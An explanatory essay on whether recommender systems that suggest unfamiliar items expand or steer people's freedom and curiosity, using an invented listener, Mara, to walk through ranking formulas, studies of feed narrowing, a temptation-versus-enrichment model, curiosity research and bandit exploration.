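# Freedom and curiosity when automated systems recommend the unfamiliar

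## The question and the ideas it depends on

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (songs, videos, articles, products) for a particular person. It is used by streaming services, online shops, news sites and social networks, which hold far more than anybody could look through. Most recommender systems work from a record of what the person has already chosen. They can use it to supply more of the same, or to suggest something unfamiliar that might become a new interest. Suggesting the unfamiliar might enlarge people's freedom, or it might just be a subtler way of steering them.

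Mara, an invented listener, plays mostly 1990s pop. On one streaming service, the software recommends more of it, first from bands she knows and then from bands that similar listeners play. She is content and rarely skips. On another service, the software inserts a Malian guitar record between two familiar songs. Mara has never searched for anything like it. The first time, she lets it run because her hands are wet from washing up. A month later she is playing it on purpose, and within a year she loves it. How, if at all, has either system affected her freedom?

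Mara could have searched for Malian guitar music on either service, on any evening, so it is too simple to say that the first system kept her in a rut and the second let her out. The second system also changed what she wants without asking her or giving a reason, and a company that meant to alter her taste purely for profit might have done the same. The first system matched the taste she already had, but that doesn't clearly make it the more respectful of the two. It also determined what she would hear next, and software had lined up a good part of the pop she "chose".

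People who run such systems face the same difficulty. In *Autonomy and Algorithms*, Rydenfelt, Lehtiniemi and colleagues (2025) analysed 11 interviews about personalised news with editors in chief and technologists at Finnish news organisations. The interviewees described personalisation as both helping and hampering readers' autonomy, depending on what they took autonomy to be, and sometimes even when they kept to one meaning. The interviews suggest that part of the disagreement is over concepts and that more data alone would not end it, though they cannot show what personalisation does to readers.

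### What a recommender does

*Recommender Systems and their Ethical Challenges* (Milano, Taddeo and Floridi) describes a recommender as a function that takes information about a person's preferences and predicts how that person would rate other items. On a large platform, this prediction is one part of a longer process. Companies guard the details, but *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) pieces together a common four-stage design from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents.

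The first stage is moderation. Automated filters remove items that break the law or the platform's rules, or flag them for lower placement later. Moderation typically treats all users alike, but every later stage is personalized. The next stage is candidate generation, in which a fast and fairly crude model cuts the remaining items, possibly millions, to about 500 that the person might like. This stage rules out most of the world's music for Mara.

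In the third stage, ranking, a slower and more accurate model gives each candidate a score. The score is mostly a weighted sum of predictions about engagement signals, that is, recorded behaviour such as a click, a like or watching time, which the system treats as evidence of what a person wants. Brown (2025), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified example from Thorburn and his co-authors, where "Pr" stands for probability and dwell time is the time a person spends on an item:

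Value = 1 × Pr(like) + 3 × Pr(comment) + 10 × Pr(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × Pr(fake account) − 7 × Pr(low-quality news) − 10 × Pr(clickbait)

The negative terms are there because no real platform ranks by engagement alone. To see the formula at work, suppose that a music service kept only the terms for likes, shares and dwell time, and measured dwell time as the fraction of a track that the listener hears. For a 1990s pop song the model predicts that Mara has a 0.30 chance of liking it and a 0.01 chance of sharing it, and that she will hear 0.9 of it. The score is 0.30 + 0.10 + 3.6 = 4.0. For the Malian track the predictions are 0.10, 0.01 and 0.4, which gives 0.10 + 0.10 + 1.6 = 1.8. The pop song wins easily. (The numbers are invented, and only the method is real.)

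The company chooses the weights, which matter as much as the predictions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms, with over 400 million daily users, reports that the platform's business goals determine its weights. The sum reflects what is good for Mara only to the extent that someone has included a term for it.

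Re-ranking, the last stage, adjusts the list as a whole. Instagram's Explore view penalizes successive posts from the same author, and YouTube has experimented with capping the number of closely similar items in a run. Platforms can have a self-interested reason to add variety. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) points out that a less varied list may hold attention better in the short term but spoil the experience over a longer period. Variety is also different from novelty. Ten songs by ten different 1990s bands would satisfy a rule against repeating authors without showing Mara anything unfamiliar.

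### Nudges, commands, advertisements and advice

A nudge is a change in how options are presented that predictably alters choices without removing options or making them much costlier. The standard example is a school cafeteria that arranges its food so that pupils pick healthier meals. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, argue that recommendations fit the idea well. A recommender shows only a small part of what is available, which they class as a hiding nudge. It also ranks some items above others and makes the items it selects more conspicuous.

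The fit is less neat in two places. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, whose 2008 book made the term popular, held that a nudge should steer people towards decisions that benefit them. By that standard, an airline website that pushes optional extras is not nudging. Later writers often use the term more loosely. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026), a study of greener shopping, defines a nudge by the outcome its designer intends. The looser usage is more helpful for Mara's case, because whether the Malian record was good for her is open to argument, and a definition should not settle it in advance.

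The other difficulty is whether people can still choose something else, and how much effort that takes. Jesse and Jannach note that a system that filters some items out entirely for a particular person no longer respects the freedom of choice that some definitions of digital nudging require. Mara can still find the music she isn't shown by using the search box, at least if she knows what to type. The effort of refusing a recommendation also depends on the interface. The Chinese platform replays a video until the user scrolls on, so refusing takes an action, whereas a shopper can ignore a row of suggested products and has to act only to accept one. Scrolling usually takes so little effort that the video feed still counts as a nudge, but even a small action can affect what people hear or watch, as when Mara first heard the record because her hands were wet.

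Jesse and Jannach think no service can avoid nudging, since a designer has to show the options in some order and every order favours something. If they are right, the system that feeds Mara 1990s pop and the one that slipped in the guitar record are both nudging her, so we can't object to the second merely because it influences her.

A recommendation differs from a command, which calls for obedience and usually has some authority or penalty behind it, because Mara loses nothing by pressing skip. It differs from an advertisement mainly in payment. The European Union's Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, defines an advertisement as information that a platform presents in return for payment specifically for promoting it. Platforms must mark advertisements as such and disclose on whose behalf they appear. A recommendation involves no such payment,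 but the platform may still have a financial interest in it. The Chinese platform earns commission when creators sell products inside their videos, so it can make money from an ordinary video it recommends.

The comparison with a friend's advice is harder. Brown imagines his partner asking him whether she should take a new job. "You should" is useful because he has known her for fourteen years. "You should, because you would make a great manager" is more useful, because she can weigh the reason and reject it if it is bad. A friend who lent Mara the guitar record could tell her what to listen for, and she could argue back. A recommender typically just draws her attention to the record and leaves her to find the reason herself. Brown does not conclude that friends are always better guides, since behavioural data may reveal things that people never tell their friends, and he thinks the two sources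 can complement each other. Still, advice with reasons engages a person's judgement in a way that a track starting to play does not.

### Freedom and autonomy

Everyday speech blurs the difference between freedom and autonomy. Freedom here concerns what a person can do and who can stop them. Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own values and reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) similarly ties freedom to the ability to act, and autonomy to whether the desires that move a person to act are independent and authentic. Someone who smokes but wishes they didn't may face no obstacle from anyone else and still fail to govern themselves in this respect.

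The words "in this one respect" matter because, as the same entry observes, addicted smokers are autonomous people in general, even if some of them are helpless about cigarettes. The entry also separates basic autonomy, the status of a responsible adult who can speak for herself, from an ideal that few people or none may reach. No playlist threatens Mara's basic autonomy. The smaller question is how far her taste in music is her own doing, and it grows when similar systems also select her news, her reading and the people she might date.

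Writers use different terms for these ideas. *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1958) distinguishes negative freedom, roughly which doors are open to a person, from positive freedom, which is being master of one's own life. Berlin's positive freedom is close to what others call autonomy. Keeping the words "freedom" and "autonomy" separate is useful because a single recommendation can affect the two differently. The guitar record may have given Mara an option she would never have found, and so more freedom on some accounts, even though it reached her by a route that bypassed her judgement.

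Four more exact conceptions of freedom bear on her case. The first measures her freedom by her possibilities, the range of things she can actually choose. Under the second, authenticity, she governs herself when she acts from desires that she understands and endorses as her own. The third is self-creation, which means becoming someone whom her past did not already settle. *The Dilemma Between Euphoria and Freedom in Recommendation Algorithms* (Brusseau, 2025) opposes this kind of freedom to the euphoria of having one's existing tastes perfectly served. The fourth, non-domination, requires that nobody hold unchecked power to interfere with her, even if they never use it. These conceptions can conflict. If a service doubled the music that Mara knows about while its owners kept the power to change what it recommends whenever they liked, she would have more possibilities but would still be dominated.

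### Two ends of a scale

A confirming recommender picks items similar to what a person, or people like them, already chose. An exploratory recommender includes items outside the person's established tastes to help them develop new ones, so it has to make people curious. According to one leading theory, curiosity comes from an information gap, which is the gap a person feels between what they know and what they want to know.

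Services as pure as Mara's two are rare, because a system can favor unfamiliar music to any degree. Suppose each track has a novelty rating, 0 for the pop song and 1 for the Malian guitar record, and the system adds *w* times that rating to the track's score. When *w* is 0, the system only confirms the listener's existing taste, and the pop song leads by 4.0 to 1.8. When *w* is above 2.2, the guitar record comes first, though nothing else about the software has changed. According to *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026), designers commonly treat exploration as a quantity to tune, through a global setting, a re-ranking rule or a trade-off in what the system rewards. An item's novelty rating also depends on the listener, since the same record would be a confirming choice for someone who grew up with Malian guitar music.

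Companies avoid the confirming end partly because a system there stops learning. If the software never plays Mara any guitar music, it collects no evidence that she might like some, so it keeps predicting that she won't. *PIE* (2023), a paper on a method for adding exploration to Facebook's video service, warns of this feedback loop, in which a system trains mainly on reactions to its own earlier recommendations. The exploratory end has a more obvious drawback, which is that a person won't like most of what is unfamiliar to them. The paper also says that searching for new interests often makes recommendations less relevant.

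Listeners seem to prefer a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar music. *Familiarizing with Music* (2025) cites earlier research in which people like music more as it becomes familiar, up to a point, and then like it less. So Mara can tire of her favourites, and an unfamiliar record starts at a disadvantage that a few more hearings might remove. A system that treats one early skip as proof of dislike will tend to underrate music that she would have needed time to enjoy.

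How far a working system can move along the scale depends partly on engineering. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026), a report from the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, notes that just giving unfamiliar content more exposure often backfires. Taobao's engineers instead went back to items that the ranking model had scored highly but that had never been shown. In large online trials, this raised the number of categories users discovered by 3.47% and the number of videos they watched to the end by 2.62%, with no significant change in total views. So a platform can add some novelty without losing its audience. These results don't show whether anyone gained a lasting interest, since a person can watch a whole video about pottery without staying interested in it.

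Recommending unfamiliar content can also benefit a company. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) links exploration to a larger pool of content in circulation, and through that to higher long-term engagement. A company may therefore send Mara the guitar record to keep her listening, which is the same reason another company sends her more 1990s pop.

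## How recommendation confirms existing preferences, and what its convenience is worth

The service that plays Mara her 1990s pop works in a loop. It records what she does, finds listeners like her and songs like her favourites, predicts how she will react to each candidate, plays the song with the highest score, and records her reaction. She ends up hearing only pop, without anyone at the company having to decide that she should, because the software predicts her behaviour as well as it can from what she has done before.

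Early recommenders asked people for ratings. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts that few users would rate everything they read or watched, so designers turned to clicks and purchases. Some companies still ask, including Meta, which surveys people on whether a post was "worth your time" and uses the answers to predict what else they will find worthwhile. But behaviour is much easier to collect, and it includes things people hardly notice doing. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the ranking code of the social network X, lists weights of 0.5 for a like and 0.004 for each second of predicted viewing, so 125 predicted seconds add as much to a post's score as a like that the model considers certain.

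Many systems have used matrix factorization to find resemblances, and Netflix relied on it about ten years ago, according to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025). The method starts from a huge, mostly empty table with a row for each person and a column for each item. It replaces the table with a short list of numbers for every person and every item. To make a prediction, it multiplies the person's numbers by the item's matching numbers and adds the results. Suppose there are only two numbers, one for 1990s pop and one for acoustic guitar. Mara's are 0.9 and 0.1, a pop song's are 0.8 and 0.1, and the Malian record's are 0 and 0.9. The pop song gets 0.72 + 0.01 = 0.73, and the record gets 0 + 0.09 = 0.09. (Real systems use many more numbers, and the numbers have no labels.) Mara's 0.1 for guitar could mean that she dislikes it or that she has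 hardly heard any, and the prediction is the same in both cases.

Predictions like these go into the value formula, whose simplified version gave the pop song 4.0 and the Malian record 1.8. The pop song would keep its lead even if Mara grew tired of pop and heard only 0.6 of each song instead of 0.9. If the other predictions stayed the same, its score would fall to 0.30 + 0.10 + 2.4 = 2.8. The Malian record would tie only if she were stopping pop songs about a third of the way through, and by then the service would probably have other pop songs to try. Meanwhile, the record goes unplayed and its score stays at 1.8, even if a few hearings would have raised it to 4.5.

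Something like this seems to have happened on the Chinese short-video platform studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. In 2022 the platform recorded videos of 28 celebrities telling viewers to go to bed. It gave these videos a small ranking boost between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users, until each user had received one. Late-night use in that group rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and was still 3.6% above the control group's eight weeks later. The researchers' explanation is that the software had been showing too little celebrity content to people who liked it, and lacked the data to detect this until the boost supplied it. Afterwards the group's feeds contained more videos about games, anime and celebrities, and fewer about books.

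The evidence for that explanation is indirect, since the researchers used changes in the feeds to infer what the software had learned. The explanation does fit the timing, because the effect outlasted the boost by weeks. The success is also awkward, since the platform discovered that a reminder to sleep could keep people up.

### Whether people's choices narrow

Simulations have long suggested that the loop makes people's choices narrower and more alike. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated communities of 100 users who received recommendations from several standard methods. It measured how alike users became by pairing similar ones and dividing the number of items both had consumed by the number that either had. When the software trained only once, users grew slightly more alike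 and then drifted apart again. When it retrained at every step, on choices it had already influenced, they kept growing more alike without getting more value from what they consumed. Those who got the least value had generally become most like the users they were paired with. The simulated users' tastes never changed, though, so the model leaves out the possibility that someone comes to love a new kind of music.

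In *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) started from real Amazon purchases and listening histories from the music site Last.fm, then simulated two further years under eight recommendation methods. They varied how often people took a recommendation, from never to always. Last.fm listeners who took more recommendations had spread their listening more evenly by the end of the two years. Yet at every setting, each person's consumption became less varied over time.

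One of those settings was zero, where people ignored the recommender, so the recommender can't be the whole cause. When simulated people chose for themselves, 40% of their options came from what they had consumed most before. Such a habit would probably narrow anyone's listening even without a recommender. The effect on the whole population also depended on the data. Most methods concentrated Amazon purchases on already popular products, whereas the change on Last.fm was mild.

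Measurements on real platforms also conflict. For *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026), researchers searched for a topic on a TikTok account and watched 25 videos about it. They then counted how many of the next 200 recommended videos were on the same topic, watching those and skipping the rest. The count was 89 for cooking, 89 for sports betting and 76 for fitness. On an account where they skipped every video, the counts were 17, 3 and 3. TikTok's feed can therefore specialize within a single long sitting. But hardly anyone watches only one topic and skips everything else, and even these accounts got more videos off the topic than on it.

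*PersonaAct* (2026) used more realistic software agents, built to imitate particular kinds of viewer. On new accounts at the Chinese video site Bilibili, the range of content also narrowed as the agents kept watching. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that the TikTok users it studied spent much of each day's viewing on a few topics, but the topics changed often, and the users liked the change. A feed can therefore look narrow on any one day and fairly broad over a month. All the TikTok figures may soon be out of date. When *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests, some results differed, including how much it matters whether a viewer watches most of a video or all of it.

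In the largest experiment, improving the recommender slightly broadened what people watched. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the other got each improvement as engineers released it. The second group watched 1.2% more distinct titles, and its viewing shifted from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles. The researchers all worked for Netflix. Because they compared a recommender with a slightly older one, their experiment can't show whether subscribers watch more widely than they would with no recommender.

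Much of the disagreement comes from what a personalized feed is compared with. It can be narrower than a feed that ignores what the viewer does and still be broader than a list of bestsellers. Zielnicki and his co-authors estimate that ranking Netflix titles purely by popularity would make viewing considerably less diverse. There is good evidence that feeds specialize quickly, but much weaker evidence that they leave people with fewer interests than they would otherwise have had. This is less reassuring for Mara than it might seem, because the least popular half of Netflix's catalogue hardly gained from the improvements. Her record would probably belong to the equivalent half on a service where few people play Malian guitar music.

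### The case for convenience

Even if Mara's listening does narrow, she may be getting what she wants. Netflix offered about 7,000 titles in the United States in October 2025, and spending ten seconds on each would take more than 19 hours. Having too many options can also cause choice overload, where choosing becomes a burden and people put it off or end up less happy with what they pick. Psychologists disagree about how common choice overload is, but searching takes time either way, and a recommender removes most of that work.

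Using a statistical model of two million Netflix users, Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that replacing the current recommender with a popularity ranking would cut engagement by 12%, and that recommending titles at random would cut it by 16%. They also asked why people to whom Netflix recommends a title are more likely to watch it than the average user would be without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference arose because these people were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 42% came from matching the title to people whom a recommendation would particularly sway, and only 7% from the general effect of showing someone a title. On these figures, the recommender succeeds mostly by selecting the right people for each title. The researchers decline to make precise claims about how much users benefit, which is wise, since a recommendation can sway people to watch a film they aren't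 glad to have seen.

In the 60-day experiment, people with the improved recommender finished about 1.3% more titles, by the researchers' measure, and gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings. They found more titles they liked, although the average title they played was no better. The TikTok users in *Counting How the Seconds Count* had a worse experience as soon as researchers secretly removed a few videos from the recommended sequence. In Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray, who co-wrote the value formula, argues more broadly that someone who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it, and that people do tend to spend time on what matters to them.

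I find the best argument for convenience in what people do with the rest of their attention.

Mara may care a lot about her garden and very little about what music plays while she washes up. If so, letting software choose the music fits her own priorities, and a service that kept testing her with unfamiliar records would be pushing a hobby on her. Nobody can deliberate about every choice, and anyone who tried would have less time for the ones they care about.

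The evidence that recommendations free up people's time is weaker. Netflix's improvements raised the share of visits that ended with someone playing something, which suggests easier searching, but they also raised total viewing by 0.37%. Viewers seem to have spent any time they saved watching more Netflix. They may have been happy to, but a company that judges its recommender by engagement has little reason to encourage them to spend that time elsewhere.

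### When behaviour is a poor guide

The case for convenience depends on Mara's behaviour being decent evidence of what she wants, and on social media, at least, it often isn't. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users. Researchers surveyed them on 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared posts from the accounts each user followed with posts in that user's algorithmic feed. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. People often reply to what angers them, and the software treats a reply as a sign of interest.

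One remedy is to rank by what people say they value. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users set their own weights on different values, and their feeds differed substantially from engagement-based ones. It isn't obvious that stated values should decide the ranking, though. People may describe themselves flatteringly in a survey, and someone who dislikes an opinion can have good reason to read it. The X study also warns that ranking by values could just echo a person's tastes. The recommender would then still confirm existing preferences, using the person's principles instead of their habits.

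Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, asked how much of their social media use people would prefer to do without. Their 2020 experiment followed about 2,000 American adults on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. According to the Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026), the study ran in three-week periods and used two treatments. The bonus treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use during one period, and they learned of the payment three weeks ahead. The limit treatment let people set a daily maximum for each app, which they usually couldn't override immediately.

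Each treatment tests for a different problem. If use stays low after the payments stop, using less now makes people want less later, which is a sign of habit. The advance warning shows whether people foresee this, since anyone who did would have a reason to start cutting down early. The limits test self-control, because a person who always used an app as much as she intended would gain nothing from them. Use stayed lower after the payments ended, the limits reduced it substantially, and participants seemed to give little thought to how habits form. From these results and an economic model, the researchers estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

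That figure depends on the model as well as the measurements. The experiment didn't include TikTok. It also counted minutes without separating recommended videos from friends' messages, so it doesn't show that recommenders cause the problem. The 2026 policy brief by the same economists, which The Hamilton Project summarizes as finding that addiction drives about one-third of use, draws on the same experiment, so it doesn't independently confirm the estimate. Still, if people wish they did even a fifth of their use less, a recommender that learns from all of it learns partly from behaviour they would disown. Setting a limit expresses a desire about one's own desires, which a log of viewing time doesn't capture.

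### Enrichment and temptation

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, turn this gap into a model. Every item has an enrichment value, which is what the person truly wants to get from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. People choose whichever option has the highest weighted mix of the two:

Choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

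The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and a low λ means temptation dominates. Ratings follow the same formula with a higher λ, because the researchers assume that people reflect more when they judge something than when they pick it. People can always choose an outside option instead, such as another app, a book or sleep.

Suppose Mara wants something to watch one evening. Her λ is 0.4 when she chooses and 0.8 when she rates. The values below are invented.

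| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour Malian concert film | 9 | 2 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| Documentary about a 1990s band | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Celebrity clips | 2 | 9 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Scrolling on another app (outside option) | 1 | 8 | 5.2 | 2.4 |

A recommender that goes by the viewer's choices offers the celebrity clips, which she watches for an enrichment of 2. One that goes only by enrichment offers just the concert film, but she prefers scrolling (5.2) to the film (4.8), so she leaves to scroll and gets 1. The best single recommendation is the documentary, which she prefers to scrolling and which gives her 6. Adding the clips beside it would lower her enrichment to 2, because she would pick them instead.

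One of the researchers had learned this from experience. Their first DVD from Netflix was the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia*, which they returned unwatched four months later. They finally saw it on a 15-hour flight, with little else to do.

The outside option can also make it better to recommend nothing. If Mara would otherwise phone her sister, with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 3, the call's choice score is 5.0. Recommending the documentary would draw her away from the call and leave her worse off. Anwar and colleagues prove that, if all these values and the probability of each outside option are known, the best strategy is to make whichever recommendation gives the highest expected enrichment in each round. In simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, their method did better than methods that rely on choices alone and methods that recommend only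 the most enriching items.

Real platforms lack that knowledge and would have to estimate it, largely from ratings. If people rate films to seem cultured, the estimates will be wrong in a new way. The model also suits services where people choose what to watch better than feeds where seeing a post means consuming it. A company that earns money from viewing time would also have to be willing to sometimes recommend nothing.

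The model gives a reason to distrust clicks, but no general reason to prefer the unfamiliar. In the example, the best recommendation is a documentary about music Mara already loves, while celebrity clips could be both tempting and completely new to her. The model also treats each item's enrichment as fixed. But the concert film might score a 9 only if Mara has spent a year listening to Malian guitar, and a 3 if she has never heard any.

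## How curiosity arises and how a system provokes it

A year of listening to Malian guitar music could change how much Mara gets out of the concert film and how much she wants to see it. The title would have meant nothing to her before, but now she might wonder who taught the guitarist, or why one song sounds so much like the blues. People are seldom curious about what they already know, or about things unconnected to anything they know. To interest Mara in unfamiliar music, a service therefore has to start from what she has already heard.

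### Why curiosity needs some knowledge

Experimental research on curiosity began in the 1950s with the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who thought that it came from a conflict between possible responses. As Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2025) formalize his theory in *The Curious U*, curiosity is proportional to the average strength of the responses multiplied by the uncertainty between them. They illustrate it with the question of which planet is the hottest. Suppose someone who knows no astronomy leans very faintly towards each of the eight planets, with a strength of 0.05. The uncertainty among eight equally likely answers is 3 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it would take to settle the matter, so the product is 0.15. Someone who hesitates between Venus and Mercury, with a strength of 0.8 for each, has only 1 bit of uncertainty but a product of 0.8. An astronomer knows that the answer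 is Venus, has no uncertainty and scores 0. (The strengths are only illustrative.)

In *The psychology of curiosity*, George Loewenstein (1994) proposed an information-gap theory, which describes curiosity as a feeling of deprivation that comes from perceiving a gap in one's knowledge or understanding. He also wanted the theory to explain why curiosity is intense but short-lived, and why satisfying it tends to disappoint.

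The difficult part for Mara is noticing the gap in her knowledge. In *The Desire for Knowledge and Wisdom*, Golman and Loewenstein distinguish between knowing an answer, knowing that one lacks it, and never having thought of the question. Before the guitar record played, Mara had no questions about Malian music, so she felt no gap, however much there was to find out. Hearing the record gave her a question. Golman and Loewenstein think people can value gaining a question for its own sake. A birdwatcher would typically rather learn the name of a songbird she had never noticed than stay unaware of the bird, even though the name hardly matters. If Golman and Loewenstein are right, a recommender can do Mara some good by raising a question she would never have asked.

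In several experiments, curiosity was highest when people knew something, but not everything, about a subject. *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (Frede, Bardach and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kang and colleagues that used 40 trivia questions. People were most curious about the answers they were moderately confident of knowing, and the more curious they were, the more time or tokens they would spend to find out. *Influence of Topic Knowledge on Curiosity* (2020) reports a similar peak among people listening to unfamiliar news stories.

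Frede and her co-authors then tried to provoke curiosity. In their first experiment, 501 people took a quiz on elephant conservation in Botswana and chose whether to read or skip each of six short chapters. Before each choice, one group saw a bar showing how much they knew about the chapter's topic, based on their quiz answers. The researchers left out everyone who read all the chapters or skipped them all, which removed more than half the sample. Among the rest, a bar at 33% roughly tripled the odds of reading, while a bar at 100% cut them to about a quarter.

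The results didn't show the predicted hump. People who saw a bar at 0% were about as likely to read as people who saw 33%, though very few scored 0%. One possible reason is that seeing a bar at 0% makes people aware of the gap in their knowledge. In a second experiment, participants knew that another quiz would follow. This time the bar also increased reading at 67%, and people who saw it learned more wherever they had something left to learn.

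The gap size that provokes the most curiosity is also open to dispute. Noordewier and van Dijk (2020), in *Deprivation and discovery motives determine how it feels to be curious*, report that smaller gaps produce more curiosity, much as a jigsaw puzzle becomes harder to leave when only a few pieces are missing. This finding fits a hump-shaped curve if curiosity grows as a very large gap shrinks and vanishes when the gap closes. It suggests that the peak may come late, when a person already knows a good deal.

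Ten and colleagues compared seven theories and argue that the hump arises because people try to learn as much as they can in limited time. Many skills improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. In one model of such learning, the benefit of a little more practice is proportional to *b* × (1 − *b*), where *b* is current competence on a scale from 0 to 1. The product is 0.09 for a near-beginner at 0.1, 0.25 at 0.5, and 0.09 again at 0.9. In subjects where learning is fastest at the very start, the same reasoning predicts that people will prefer whatever is newest to them, and there will be no hump.

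Curiosity may also depend on what people expect to encounter again. According to a theory by Dubey and Griffiths, which Ten and colleagues and Frede and colleagues both discuss, people are most curious about information they expect to learn from and use later. On this theory, half-known things are the best to learn about when familiar things are the most likely to recur, but the least-known things are best when everything is equally likely to recur. If the theory is right, a recommender affects curiosity partly by deciding what people will encounter again. For example, Mara has little reason to learn about Malian guitar if her service will never play it again.

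### Pleasant interest and the itch to know

Wondering about something can be enjoyable, or it can be a discomfort that a person wants to end. *Curiosity in younger and older adults* (2026) uses a questionnaire that separates these feelings, with some statements about the pleasure of exploring new ideas and others about being unable to rest until a nagging question is answered. Loewenstein's theory is mainly about the nagging kind. *An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* (2025) points out that many researchers don't accept that curiosity is generally unpleasant.

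Noordewier and van Dijk think most curiosity contains both feelings, in proportions that vary with the person and the gap. A small, specific gap that stays open for a long time feels worst. In one study they review, among people curious about what was in a video, those who expected a long wait to find out felt worse than those who expected to find out soon. They expect wandering around an unknown city to be more enjoyable, because the person has no particular answer in view. *A Japan-origin motivational framework for diversive and specific curiosity* (2026) recounts a related distinction that Berlyne drew earlier, between exploring to resolve a particular uncertainty and exploring out of boredom to find anything new.

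A recommender can provoke either feeling. It can play the whole guitar record and show Mara who is playing, or it can cut the song off after 20 seconds and make her tap to hear the rest. *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?* (Li and Tuzhilin, 2026) mentions commercials that withhold the sponsor's name until the end and headlines that leave out the key fact of a story. Such techniques provoke curiosity even when the answer is worth little. People will also satisfy their curiosity about things they know are bad, such as a box that gives electric shocks. A click therefore shows that someone wanted the answer, but not that they enjoyed wondering about it or were glad to learn it.

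### Novelty, diversity, unexpectedness and serendipity

Engineers who build recommenders have rarely tried to measure curiosity. They have usually measured other qualities, whose names are easy to confuse. Novelty means that an item is new or unfamiliar to the person. Diversity is how much the items in a list differ from one another. Unexpectedness is how much an item differs from what the person would have expected to see. Serendipity means finding something valuable without looking for it, and engineers commonly treat it as unexpectedness combined with relevance.

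A new single by Mara's favourite band is novel but hardly unexpected. A nursery rhyme she has known since childhood would be unexpected among her pop songs, but not novel. The guitar record was both novel and unexpected when it first played, but it wasn't serendipitous until she got something out of it.

Serendipity as engineers define it is awkward to measure, because systems often treat relevance as closeness to a person's past choices and unexpectedness as distance from them. In *What Is Serendipity?*, Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025) interviewed 17 people in Belgium about valuable things they had discovered through recommendations, and concluded that users experience a serendipitous discovery as fortuitous, refreshing and enriching.

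A discovery is fortuitous if the person wasn't searching for it and it was also unexpected, hard to find, or the answer to a wish they hadn't recognized. It is refreshing if it is new to them, unlike their usual choices, or something they once loved and had drifted away from. One man heard an old Taylor Swift song in a TikTok trend, started listening to her again, and eventually collected her records and travelled to a concert. A discovery is enriching if it intrigues, inspires, helps or moves the person, or improves their life in some way, without also harming or discouraging them.

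Because a discovery must be fortuitous, refreshing and enriching, Binst and colleagues object to the common practice of adding up separate scores for these qualities. A video that scored 9 for fortuitous, 9 for refreshing and 0 for enriching would tie with one that scored 6 on each, although the first was worthless to the viewer. They suggest setting a minimum score for each quality.

The interviews also include both discoveries that broaden a taste and discoveries that deepen one. The online shop Zalando recommended moccasins to one man who would never have looked for any, and he gradually came to like the style. Another man found a new wave band from Belarus on Spotify, in a style close to what he already liked. He and his friends now go to new wave parties, and to a festival in The Hague every year. The shoes are more like Mara's guitar record, but a recommender that confirms existing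 tastes can also produce serendipity, and finding the band seems to have made more difference to a person's life than finding the shoes did.

Ten of the 17 interviewees were between 20 and 30, and the group mostly discussed large international platforms, so other people may describe serendipity differently. Many interviewees struggled to think of a recommendation that had improved their lives, but some unusual recommendations succeeded. One woman enjoyed the series *Squid Game*, which was nothing like what she normally watched, but she said unusual things have to be intriguing. Curiosity gets a person to try the item, and they can tell whether the find was serendipitous only after trying it.

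### Exploring for the system and exploring for the user

A service can play Mara something unfamiliar because she might be curious about it, or because the service needs information about her. Bandit methods do so for the second reason. They are named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them has to decide how often to pull the lever that has paid best so far, and how often to try the others in case one pays better.

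A simple bandit method adds a bonus to each option's average result and shrinks the bonus as evidence accumulates. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of plays. The service has played pop to Mara 100 times and she has liked 30 songs, so pop scores 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. It has played Malian guitar once and she didn't like it, so guitar scores 0 + 0.50 = 0.50. Guitar has the higher score, so the service plays it again. If she dislikes the second song, guitar's score falls to 0.354, which is still above pop's. If she dislikes a third, it falls to 0.289 and the service goes back to pop. This breaks the confirming recommender's feedback loop, but Mara gets only three chances to start liking the music.

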